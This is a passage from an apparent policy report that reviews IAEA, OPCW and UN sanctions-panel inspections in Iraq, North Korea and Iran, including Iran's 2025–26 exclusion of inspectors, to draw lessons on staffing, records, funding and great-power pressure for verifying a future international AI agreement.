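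The agency asked to take samples at both sites. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and the agency was relying on a third party's information. North Korea also accused IAEA officials of bias. In April 1993 the agency's Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. A decade later the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration. Inspectors had taken about two months to find that the declaration was inconsistent, but without more access they could not determine how much plutonium was missing.

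### Natanz and the missing gas

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak (Gerami and Goldschmidt 2012). IAEA inspectors had been working in Iran since the mid-1970s. But the rules Iran then followed did not require it to describe a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Iran could therefore build a large enrichment plant while inspectors continued their routine visits elsewhere.

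The exiles correctly located the Natanz site but were apparently wrong that it would make reactor fuel. ISIS (2002), the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, used their information to find the site in commercial satellite images and concluded that it was more likely a plant for enriching uranium with gas centrifuges.

The exiles may not have been first. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis cited a trade-press report that the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates of both sites in mid-2002. That seems credible because, according to Lewis, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed the timing of the briefing. Lewis inferred that someone then leaked the intelligence to the exiles. Either way, the discovery came from outside the inspectorate.

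ElBaradei first visited Natanz in February 2003, after a visit planned for October 2002 was postponed. Iran told him that it had developed its centrifuges with computer simulations and had never tested them with nuclear material. Inspectors disproved that account over the next eight months.

In 1991, Iran imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, without reporting it. Inspectors first noticed that one of the cylinders was lighter than it should have been. Iran said that 1.9 kg had leaked through faulty valves, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). The agency's centrifuge experts then visited Natanz and judged that nobody could have reached that level of technology without testing machines with the gas, the IAEA reported in August.

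Swipe samples from Natanz contained particles of highly enriched uranium, although Iran said no nuclear material had entered the plant before the inspectors took them. Iran blamed the contamination on imported parts. It at first refused to let the inspectors sample the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where it had made centrifuge components. By the time Iran allowed sampling in August, it had considerably altered the building, but the swipes still picked up enriched uranium.

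In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the missing 1.9 kg of gas to test centrifuges at the workshop. It had been developing centrifuges for 18 years, according to the IAEA report of November 2003. At that point the agency had not yet established where the highly enriched particles came from, so Iran's explanation for them might have been true. The agency also had no evidence that the undeclared work was part of a weapons program. By going inside, inspectors had learned that Iran's history of its program was false, but not what the program was for.

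Inspectors could also visit the right place and see nothing wrong. Published reports had alleged that Iran was enriching uranium near the town of Hashtgerd, and in August 2003 inspectors went to a laser laboratory there and saw no apparent enrichment work. Iran later admitted that it had set up a pilot plant for laser enrichment at the laboratory in 2000 and had dismantled the equipment three months before the visit. Similar reports about an industrial complex at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, led inspectors to three locations where they saw no sign of enrichment.

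### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

By late 2002 Iraq had gone almost four years without inspections, and the American and British governments said it was trying to build nuclear weapons again. The IAEA could not tell whether this was true. It had studied satellite images and, from May 2002, reviewed contracts for exports to Iraq, but Baute wrote that neither was nearly enough to establish what was happening there. Defectors could embellish or invent stories that nobody could check. ElBaradei told the Security Council that "no remote analysis can replace on-site inspection", in a statement published by the IAEA.

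Inspectors could check such claims once they returned. By 7 March 2003 they had carried out 218 nuclear inspections, according to Dawn, and ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear program. He also rejected two prominent pieces of evidence. Documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger were not authentic. Democracy Now! (2003) reported that aluminum tubes Washington had linked to enrichment were for rockets, as Iraq had said. Access to Iraq probably mattered more for assessing the tubes than the documents, which experts could examine anywhere.

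Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, wrote in 2004 that nothing found after the invasion had contradicted this assessment. He had an obvious interest in saying so. But David Kay, who had led the American search for weapons, conceded in a *Newsweek* article quoted alongside Baute's that "we were all wrong". Kay had also been chief inspector on the 1991 mission that caught the convoy, so he knew how well Iraq could hide things.

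The inspectors were more cautious than later accounts sometimes suggest. ElBaradei wanted time to investigate whether Iraq had tried to restart its program between 1998 and 2002. Blix needed months to settle open questions about other weapons. According to the United Nations, his inspectors had found that Iraq had rebuilt the chambers UNSCOM had destroyed, which were used to cast missile motors. PBS (2003) reported his complaint that it was hard to interview Iraqis free of pressure inside Iraq. The inspectors left in mid-March, before they could finish.

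Iraq also shows that it takes more work to clear a country than to prove it is hiding something. One convoy was enough to prove concealment in 1991, while more than 200 inspections supported only a provisional finding in 2003 that Iraq was not hiding a nuclear program.

### What the four cases support

| Case | What the state hid | Who pointed to it first | What entry added | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
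| Iraq before 1991 | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | Foreign intelligence, helped by clues from the first postwar inspection | Photographs, documents and checks on Iraq's declarations | About a decade undetected; under eight weeks from the first wide-access inspection to an admission |
| North Korea, 1992 | Some of its plutonium separation | IAEA inspectors, at a plant that US satellites had already spotted | Samples that contradicted the declaration | About two months; amount still unknown a decade later |
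| Iran, 2002–03 | Centrifuge and laser enrichment | An exile group in public; reportedly US intelligence before that | Missing gas, swipe samples and expert judgment | 14 months from the press conference to the main admission |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | No revived nuclear program, as it turned out | US and British governments, wrongly | Checks on specific claims | Just over three months to a provisional finding |

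Outsiders were good at pointing to undeclared sites, such as Natanz and the North Korean waste sites. They also raised false alarms, most disastrously over Iraq in 2003. Inspectors were better at telling which suspicions were true, but they often needed others to tell them where to look, and a state that had time to clean up could mislead them.

Routine visits to declared sites have the weakest record. In Iraq and Iran, they continued for years while secret work went on elsewhere, and the lack of bad news probably reassured other governments more than it should have. Such visits are still useful. Inspectors found that North Korea's declaration was false by comparing it with physical evidence at a plant it had declared.

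The cases cannot show how often any of these methods works. They are well known because a secret came out or a war followed, so they are not a random sample. Nobody can count the programs that both satellites and inspectors missed. Intelligence agencies also keep some successes secret, and inspectors resolve many discrepancies without publicity. Much of the evidence for what inspectors achieved comes from the IAEA and its staff.

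With that caution, the cases suggest that an AI agreement should have a way to act on outside tips, including tips about unregistered buildings. Power supply could be a useful clue, as it was at Tarmiya. Inspectors would also have to follow up quickly. Iran had removed the enrichment equipment from its laser laboratory before inspectors arrived, and a finished training run would leave no particles to sample.

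## What happens when a state shuts inspectors out

Even with a treaty right to enter, inspectors can follow up a tip only if the host state lets them in. Critics therefore object that inspection rights last only as long as the host chooses to honor them. Iran is the best recent test of this objection. Its safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974, yet by November 2026 the only nuclear site IAEA inspectors could visit there was the Bushehr power plant.

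### From fewer visits to almost none

Iran first cut back monitoring in peacetime. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified, and inspectors could no longer visit undeclared places at short notice. They also lost access to the workshops where Iran made, assembled and tested centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under a 2015 deal that limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

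Iran also stopped following the rule that a state must report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. It went back to the older rule, under which it had built Natanz without telling the IAEA. The agency maintains that Iran had no right to drop the newer rule.

Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure their output, so by mid-2025 the agency had a good count of Iran's declared uranium. But it had a poor idea of how many centrifuges the country owned.

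On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that day. They have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is. Iran would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it under a rule it dropped in 2021.

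The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA had stopped its inspections when the bombing started, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Inspections depended on more than Iran's consent, because two other governments had made them too dangerous to continue. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but it had no way to force Iran to admit inspectors.

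Inspectors regained some access. They returned to Bushehr in late August, and on 9 September IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an understanding in Cairo that set out procedures for inspections and reports covering all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The IAEA (2025) did not publish the text. In October and November, inspectors made ten visits to seven undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

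On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution urging Iran to comply fully, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran declared the Cairo understanding void the same day but kept admitting inspectors to some sites. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but none of the bombed ones, which had held the uranium of most concern.

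The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped work again. It was back at Bushehr at the start of June.

Wider access seemed possible on 17 June, when Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum meant to lead to an end to the war. It left the fate of the enriched uranium stockpile to a final agreement, with dilution on site under IAEA supervision as one option, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, a condensed Persian version of the IAEA's November report. "Obviously, to do that, we will have to inspect," Grossi told reporters, according to WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*. A day earlier, Iran's foreign ministry had said that no inspections of the bombed sites were planned.

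Grossi's reading was reasonable, but the supervision depended on a final agreement that the two governments had 60 days to negotiate. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, after three weeks. The IAEA also gave notice of visits to a research reactor and a laboratory in Tehran. Inspectors had seen both sites the previous autumn, but this time Iran did not let them in.

In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, but Iran did not soften its position. In November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would get no access until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand access unless it first condemned the attacks, according to JNS's *Iran*. Members of parliament had by then received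 a bill for "automatic" withdrawal from the NPT, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *باید پای گروسی را از برنامه هسته‌ای ایران کوتاه کنیم*. Savage Minds' newsletter article *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* described the same deadlock in early December.

### What the IAEA still knows about the uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. It had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the other 8 kg, partly from the plants' past output. If the whole stock was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), more than ten times the agency's significant quantity of 25 kg. Bomb material is usually enriched to about 90%, and going from 60% to 90% is a short technical step.

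The agency can't say how much of that uranium Iran still has, what form it is in or where it is. It wrote in its November 2026 report that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This is a much weaker claim than a finding that Iran has diverted material, and the IAEA has offered no proof of diversion.

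The agency does have some evidence from outside. Grossi said in June that most observers thought the stockpile was still near Isfahan. In October he said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly using the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing and asked to check the tunnels, but Iran did not agree.

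Access to Iran had shrunk at different times for different parts of its nuclear program, so the IAEA's knowledge was also uneven.

| What the IAEA monitors | Last access | What it knew in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | September–October 2026 | Results of regular inspections |
| Other undamaged facilities with nuclear material | Between October 2025 and February 2026 | No current information |
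| Uranium at the bombed facilities | Before 13 June 2025 | An estimate for that date only |
| Centrifuge workshops | February 2021 | No current count of centrifuges |
| Undeclared places | February 2021 | No assurance that secret material or work is absent |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | Exact location unknown |

### How a gap damages the record

When inspectors leave, their last measurement starts to go out of date. Until June 2025 the IAEA could measure Iran's stock of uranium, add what the plants produced and check the result on the next visit. After that, it had its last measurement but no reliable information about what Iran had added or removed. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month. It fell behind that schedule in July 2025 and was still behind in November 2026.

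The longer inspectors are shut out, the more things could have happened to Iran's uranium. Iran could have left it alone, moved it, enriched some of it further or lost some under rubble. Satellite images can suggest that a few of these are less likely, for instance by showing that nobody has rebuilt a large plant, but they can't rule out a small workshop in a tunnel.

When inspectors return, they can measure whatever the host shows them. Suppose they find 420 kg of Iran's 60% uranium. The shortfall would be 20.9 kg, which contains about 12.5 kg of uranium-235, or half a significant quantity. That would be alarming at an intact store, but if the store had been bombed, Iran could say that the strikes had burst some containers, and inspectors might not be able to prove otherwise.

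If the inspectors instead found all 440.9 kg in its original containers, with every seal intact, they would recover most of the history of those containers. They would still not know whether Iran had enriched other uranium at a plant they had never visited.

The missing record of centrifuges is harder to repair. The agency knows roughly how much uranium to expect, so it can calculate a shortfall. It has no such figure for centrifuges because it has not seen the workshops that make them since February 2021. If Iran presented 10,000 centrifuges, inspectors could not tell whether it had made 12,000. They could study factory records and purchases of materials, but they would depend on Iran for much of that evidence. Physical traces sometimes help too, as they did in North Korea in 1992.

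This problem would be worse for data centers. Inspectors who returned after three months might find that no chips had been moved, but the operator could have used them to train a prohibited model in the meantime. Only tamper-proof records kept throughout the inspectors' absence would reveal it.

### North Korea from the outside

North Korea has kept IAEA inspectors out since April 2009, when it expelled those monitoring shut-down plants at Yongbyon. The agency now studies the country through satellite images and open sources such as state media, and reports to its members every year. In 2017 it set up a dedicated team for this work.

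In November 2010 North Korean officials took the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker into a hall at Yongbyon that they said contained 2,000 centrifuges. They had installed the plant after the inspectors left, in a building that had belonged to the old fuel factory. Satellites could photograph the roof but not the machines inside, which Hecker could describe only because North Korea wanted him to see them.

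Open sources have sometimes provided more information. In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, in a centrifuge hall. The IAEA compared them with what it knew of a complex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, and judged the hall consistent with the main building there. Its analysts could do this because they had been following the site for years.

This work closely resembles what the UN panel of experts did, but the panel ended in 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal. By then the IAEA had been shut out of North Korea for 15 years, but it had kept its old measurements and its analysts. That gives any future inspectors a starting point, although it becomes less useful as North Korea builds plants that inspectors have never seen.

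The IAEA has a stronger legal basis for returning to Iran than to North Korea. Iran is still bound by its safeguards agreement, and the IAEA told its members in November 2026 that it could resume work at short notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors could return without a new treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT and would probably have to negotiate new terms before letting inspectors back in. If Iran also left the NPT, the IAEA could lose its right to inspect there.

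### A failure or an early warning

There is a strong case that inspection failed in Iran. Inspectors spent years documenting a growing stock of highly enriched uranium, then lost track of it during a war fought partly over that stock. Other governments most needed an accurate count when Iran was least willing to provide one. An AI agreement could break down in the same way. In a crisis, the United States and China would each want to know how the other was using its data centers, and each would have more reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its own.

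Defenders of inspection can answer that the refusal was useful information. Because Iran had a duty to admit inspectors, the IAEA could record each missed visit and report it to other governments. Those governments knew in 2021 that Iran had closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, more than four years before the bombing. Without that duty, a closed workshop would have been normal and drawn much less attention. North Korea's refusal to open two suspected waste sites in 1993 also gave a public warning, as did Syria's later refusal to admit chemical weapons investigators.

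How much a refusal reveals depends on whether an honest state would have refused too. Suppose other governments think there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating. In peacetime, they expect a cheating state to refuse inspectors 90% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time. If the state refuses, the chance that it is cheating rises to about 69%:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

Now suppose an honest government would refuse inspectors 60% of the time after being bombed. A refusal would then raise the probability that the state is cheating to only about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a refusal is much harder to interpret after an attack.

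Iran has reasons for keeping inspectors out that an honest government might share. In a note published in Mehr News Agency's *ايران*, its mission in Vienna argues that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. Gharibabadi also accused the IAEA of seeking access to the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. He offered no proof of that motive, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because a report that uranium had survived in a particular tunnel would help anyone planning to bomb it again, and Trump was still threatening to attack.

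Fear of another attack does not fully explain Iran's conduct. Iran could have reported how much uranium remained without giving its location, and it also turned inspectors away from undamaged buildings they had visited months earlier. Its 2021 cuts to inspectors' access came before the bombing, though Iran could present them as retaliation for the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal. On balance, those cuts were a clearer warning than the refusals after June 2025, which mostly left other governments uncertain.

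An AI agreement could reduce the guessing by stating what a host must still provide if an attack, accident or security alert makes a visit unsafe. The host might have to send a written inventory within a fixed number of days, keep remote instruments running and name a date for the next inspection. A host that refused would have fewer innocent explanations. The Cairo understanding addressed some of the same issues, but Iran and the IAEA had to negotiate it after the bombing, and it lasted 72 days.

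## Continuity of staff, records and money

The IAEA's work on North Korea shows the value of old records and experienced analysts. But even permanent bodies have staff turnover. The OPCW makes most of its staff leave after seven years, and the IAEA also rotates its staff.

### How long people stay

Panel experts have the shortest contracts. In 2026 the UN advertised for a finance expert on Libya for an initial 15 months (*Finance Expert*) and a regional expert on Sudan for an initial 12 months (*Regional Issues Expert*). The Sudan contract depended on the Security Council renewing the mandate and the UN approving the funding. Both experts would work from home when they were not traveling, so a newcomer would have few chances to learn from colleagues in person.

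Experts can serve more than one term. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, for instance, served on the North Korea panel for about four years. The panels also work under the Security Council Subsidiary Organs Branch, a permanent office of the UN Secretariat, according to the UN vacancy notice *Armed Groups*. The Branch's staff remain when a panel ends and can pass on files and working methods, though they manage investigators rather than investigate themselves.

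A recent OPCW job notice for a legal officer offered a first contract of two years with six months' probation (OPCW's *Policy and Legal Coordination Officer*). The seven-year limit on service dates from 1999, when the members made the OPCW a "non-career organisation" (OPCW, 2003). If all 200 or so inspectors stayed for seven years and left at a steady rate, about 29 would go each year. The average inspector would have three and a half years' experience at the OPCW, less than Kleine-Ahlbrandt had on her panel when she left.

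The OPCW's advantage is that its staff leave at different times. In this example, about 170 inspectors would still be there to train the 29 newcomers, whereas a panel's experts all lose their jobs on the day its mandate ends.

Even so, the limit has caused enough trouble that the OPCW's members have loosened it twice. In 2023 they acknowledged that it could make the secretariat less effective, and noted that comparable organizations applied such limits more flexibly. They let the director-general keep up to 10 people at a time for as many as three extra years (OPCW (2023)). In March 2025 the Executive Council also let him rehire former staff for one more seven-year term, normally after a break of at least three years (OPCW (2025)). No more than 20 rehired staff can work there at once, so the two exceptions together cover at most 30 posts, or about 6% of the staff. The council is due to review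 the extensions around the end of 2026 and the rehiring in 2027.

Both decisions stress the need to recruit from as many countries as possible, which is easier if posts open up regularly. The members also want departing staff to pass on what they know through mentoring and knowledge-transfer sessions. Departing staff have no experience of challenge inspections to pass on, because nobody has ever carried one out, so the OPCW assigns inspectorate staff to plan training and exercises for these inspections. A panel with a one-year mandate could hardly spare anyone for this work.

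A seven-year limit on staff tenure might suit an AI inspectorate better than a chemical one. AI hardware changes so quickly that an inspector who left a chip company seven years ago would have a lot to relearn, while new recruits would bring recent experience. But an AI company might want to hire departing inspectors for what they had seen at its competitors, so the agreement would need rules on where inspectors could work next.

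### The Iran panel, then and now

The Security Council created a panel of experts on Iran in 2010 and disbanded it on 16 January 2016, when the 2015 nuclear deal took effect. That April the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank, and Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy held a workshop for former members of the panel. Izewicz's *Lessons learned from the work of the UN Panel of Experts* summarizes the former members' views without naming them.

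The former members said the panel had struggled to build expertise. They had no shared training and taught themselves what they needed, sometimes not well enough. On Iran's ballistic missiles, they often had to rely on official statements or outside experts. They had no money for outside experts or research assistants, and no regular access to laboratories that could test seized materials. They turned for help to friends, professional contacts and LinkedIn groups of banking specialists.

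Personal contacts also mattered in dealing with governments. The panel officially wrote to governments through their UN missions in New York, but the missions did not always communicate well with their capitals. The experts often got further with officials they had met on an earlier inspection or consultation. When they had no such contacts and the official route failed, their investigations produced nothing tangible. A successor with access to the panel's old letters would still lack these relationships. Some of them broke down while the panel still existed, after its confidential reports were leaked.

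The former members made few recommendations. They urged the UN Secretariat, which was taking over the monitoring, to reach companies through trade shows and industry associations, as they had done. They also thought a panel needed more support from the UN and the ability to name uncooperative governments in its annual reports. Izewicz reported no discussion of what had happened to the panel's files or how to preserve its members' expertise.

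Ten years later, the UN needed an Iran panel again. According to its budget officials, the old sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, along with a panel authorized until 26 September 2026. An automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee* shows that governments were still arguing over whether to pay for the experts on 18 March 2026, almost halfway through the panel's authorized term. An advisory committee recommended paying for two support staff but not for the experts. It cited slow progress in setting up the panel, the coming review of the panel's mandate and changed conditions in Iran. Russia and China opposed any spending because they denied that the sanctions had lawfully returned.

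The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reported that diplomats expected a vote on 17 September 2026 and thought both countries might use their vetoes. Any experts appointed under this mandate would have had little time to investigate and would first have had to catch up on a decade of Iranian procurement. The IAEA had lost access to most of Iran's nuclear sites by then, but it still had its records from the intervening years.

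### UNMOVIC's people and its sealed archive

UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq before the 2003 invasion, had far more to preserve than the Iran panel. Its staff included trained inspectors, and it held files from its own work and that of its predecessor, UNSCOM. Many inspectors and Security Council members originally expected UNSCOM to finish in about a year, according to a later history by UNMOVIC, but the two commissions together lasted almost 17 years.

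UNMOVIC's inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, but the UN Security Council could not agree on how to close the commission, as Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* explains. The commission kept sending reports for four years with no real work to do. One dispute was over whether to preserve its experience, for example with a roster of experts whom the UN could call on again. In June 2007 the Council ended the mandate on terms that covered the archive, property and money but did not create a roster.

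UNMOVIC closed on 29 February 2008, and all staff contracts ended that day except those of three support workers, who stayed another three months. In June, after the staff had gone, the Secretary-General told the Council that the world could benefit if someone found practical ways to preserve the commission's expertise.

The inspectors' files survived, but they are hard to use. They include Iraq's declarations, inspection reports, the names of companies that had supplied its weapons programs, and intelligence that governments had shared in confidence. Some of this material could help another country build weapons, so the UN Security Council had good reason to restrict it. The Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007) proposed sealing confidential papers for 30 years and strictly confidential ones for 60.

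The letter also allowed earlier access case by case, including for the IAEA and the OPCW. A three-person committee would consider each request and send its recommendation to the Council. The Council would approve it if no member objected, so any one member could stop a new inspectorate from seeing an old inspection report.

A 30-year seal would make an AI archive useless to a successor body, because the chips it describes would be obsolete by the time it opened. But governments and companies would hand over less if they expected another body to read their information a few years later. The drafters of an AI agreement could decide from the start which records a successor would receive. Chip serial numbers and inspection reports might pass to it automatically, while intelligence tips and details of a company's models stayed sealed. Governments and companies would then know the rules before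 supplying anything, and no government could block the transfer afterwards.

### What the people cost

The UN asked for $2.5 million for 2026 to pay for the revived Iran panel's eight experts, three support posts and operating costs. The table compares that with the OPCW's spending.

| | Iran panel, proposed for 2026 | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $2.5 million | €83 million |
| Investigators or inspectors | 8 | About 200 |
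| Everyone, including support staff | 11 | About 500 |
| Cost per investigator or inspector | About $310,000 | About €415,000 |
| Cost per person | About $227,000 | About €166,000 |

These comparisons are rough because the OPCW's budget also pays for equipment, meetings and work unrelated to inspection. Without adjusting for the exchange rate, the OPCW spends only about a third more per inspector than the UN proposed to spend per panel expert. A panel is cheap mainly because it is small. An AI agreement that needed 200 people to visit data centers would save much less by making them temporary, and it would have to recruit and train staff again for each new mandate.

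Closing a body also costs money. UNMOVIC still had $12 million set aside to finish its liquidation, almost five times the proposed annual budget for the Iran panel.

### The UN cash shortage

Panels and treaty bodies both depend on governments paying their dues. By May 2025 governments owed the UN $2.4 billion for its regular budget and $2.7 billion for peacekeeping, according to Global Issues' *UN faces deepening financial crisis, urges members to pay up* (2025). The UN had to save at least $600 million that year from a regular budget of $3.72 billion. Global Governance Institute's *Reforming the UN during a financial crisis* blamed the crisis on American non-payment and late payment by China. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN80 Solvency Imperative* later put the debt at $1.9 billion, of which the United States owed $1.5 billion. The budget fell to $3.45 billion for 2026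 (IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*).

The UN froze hiring in March 2025, and its financial controller sent a memo on the cash crisis to the heads of departments and special political missions (Global Issues, *A Cash Crisis Forces UN to Re-Figure its Budget*, 2025). The UN's *Proposed programme budget for 2024* (2023) includes sanctions panels among those missions. In December, Secretary-General António Guterres said posts were empty simply because people had left and the UN could not afford to replace them (UN News, 2025). He was not speaking about panels in particular.

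In 2025, one panel started late. The Security Council renewed the mandate of its experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 30 June, but the Secretary-General did not appoint five of the six until 29 August. The sixth, the humanitarian expert, had still not been appointed when the group wrote its *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (Varga, Zounmenou and colleagues, 2025). The experts ended their investigations for that report on 10 November, so they had about ten weeks. They limited the report to the crisis around one rebel group, the M23, and left other subjects for later.

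The cash shortage may have made the delays worse, but it probably did not create the problem. The timing suggests a link, though Varga and colleagues did not give a cause. Panel members had complained to LeBrun and Rigual about similar delays in 2015, long before the hiring freeze. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) also found that the Secretariat had tried to protect its direct support to the Council from cuts.

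Politics can also slow the committees. According to Security Council Report's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), the Council's members had still not agreed in June 2026 on who would chair the committees, so Colombia, that month's Council president, led the meeting on the Congo experts' final report. The Council then unanimously renewed the experts' mandate until 1 August 2027.

Treaty bodies can also run short of money, as the OPCW did in 2026. But the OPCW kept its legal mandate and its files during the shortage, and could restart inspections once members paid. The Iran panel did not yet have any experts, so it had no work to pause.

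### What a temporary body could inherit

An AI agreement could give a temporary body some of these advantages, most simply by overlapping its members' terms. If a panel had eight experts on two-year contracts and replaced four each year, half of them would always have at least a year's experience. Those four could also keep working while the UN hired the others, so a delay like the one in 2025 would not stop the whole panel. The Council would have to authorize the panel for more than a year at a time, and overlapping terms would not help if a veto ended the panel.

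A standing roster would protect against that if its members trained regularly on current chips, took part in joint exercises, and had employers willing to release them at short notice. Otherwise they could start as slowly as UNSCOM's first missile and chemical teams did. A small permanent office could run the exercises and maintain the archive between mandates.

Laboratories are harder to keep ready. A temporary body could send samples to outside laboratories, as the OPCW does, but someone has to test those laboratories' proficiency even when there is nothing to investigate. For AI, a laboratory would need examples of each new generation of chips to recognize one that had been tampered with, and it could not collect these in the first weeks of an inquiry.

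A baseline, meaning a record of what is normal at a particular site, is the part of institutional memory that a temporary body would find hardest to borrow. If instruments had logged a data center's power use for two years and recorded a 30% jump that lasted ten weeks, inspectors would know which weeks to ask about. A team that first arrived after the jump would see only normal power use and would have to rely on the operator's records for the earlier period. Seals and meters could keep recording between mandates, but somebody outside the operator's control would have to check them, replace them when they failed, and keep the data.

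## How great powers put pressure on each kind of body

Yearly renewal also gives every permanent member of the Security Council a regular chance to demand changes to a panel, and to end it if the others refuse. Permanent inspectorates don't need their mandates renewed, which their supporters see as an advantage, but governments have still put pressure on them through their budgets, leaders and inspectors.

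### Inside the North Korea panel

The North Korea panel always included an expert from each permanent member of the UN Security Council, plus Japan and South Korea. *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024) mentions long-standing suspicions that some of the experts were not fully independent of their governments. In 2021 the Chinese expert took the very unusual step of adding dissenting footnotes to a report.

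Governments also tried to shorten the reports. In NK Pro's *UN Panel of Experts*, a set of interviews with five former members, Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt said that pressing the UN Secretariat to lower the word limit was an easy way to mute the panel. The midterm report of August 2019 was half the usual length. China then reportedly led an effort to cut the 2020 midterm report from 20,000 words to 8,000. The 2018 midterm report never came out, after the United States accused Russia of pressing the experts to amend it, which Russia denied.

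Katsu Furukawa, another former member, thought the panel had made itself easier to attack by relying too heavily, from about 2017, on information from single, unnamed governments. He said his own colleagues had checked such material against other sources. If one government supplies all the evidence, others can call it a mere allegation, and the experts end up arguing over whom to believe. Kleine-Ahlbrandt put more of the blame on China, which she said rejected satellite images even when they were perfectly clear. Both may be right, since better sourcing would have removed a fair objection but probably would not have satisfied a government that disliked the finding.

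Furukawa said that nearly all governments, including South Korea's, called the panel unreliable when it investigated their citizens or companies. Russia and China complained for much the same reasons as other governments, but had more power to act on their complaints.

By August 2023, Eric Penton-Voak, the British former coordinator of the North Korea sanctions panel, was calling its forthcoming report "inevitably and fundamentally diluted" (Lee, 2023, *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*). He said Chinese and Russian objections had kept out larger questions, such as the failure of major states to apply the sanctions, but had left plenty of detail on individual companies and people.

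Penton-Voak had lost his own post that April. During the renewal talks in March, Russia had proposed requiring the Secretariat to get the sanctions committee's consent before appointing experts or the coordinator, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2023). Since the committee works by consensus, any member could then have blocked a coordinator. Other governments refused, and the Council renewed the panel 15 to 0 without the change. George Lopez, the panel's American expert at the time, recalled in USIP's *With Russia’s U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?* that China then insisted the panel could not survive without a new coordinator. NK News, citing unnamed sources, reported that a last-minute compromise forced Penton-Voak out. China thus got much of what Russia had failed to get in the resolution, through private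 pressure that does not appear in the public record.

Most of these inside accounts come from one side, because the Chinese and Russian former members declined to speak to NK Pro. At least one of China's complaints, about leaks, was reasonable. The panel's report had leaked to the press in February 2023, and former members of the Iran panel had said that leaks damaged their relations with governments.

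### The veto of 28 March 2024

The United States wrote five drafts of the 2024 resolution to renew the North Korea panel's mandate in less than four weeks, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). China wanted to drop the midterm report and have the committee endorse the panel's report before the Council received it. The endorsement step would have given China and Russia a veto over the text. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire every year unless the Council renewed them.

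Russia vetoed the final draft despite some concessions. The midterm report would have been confidential, the committee would have reported to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, and the Council would have said it was prepared to review the sanctions by April 2025.

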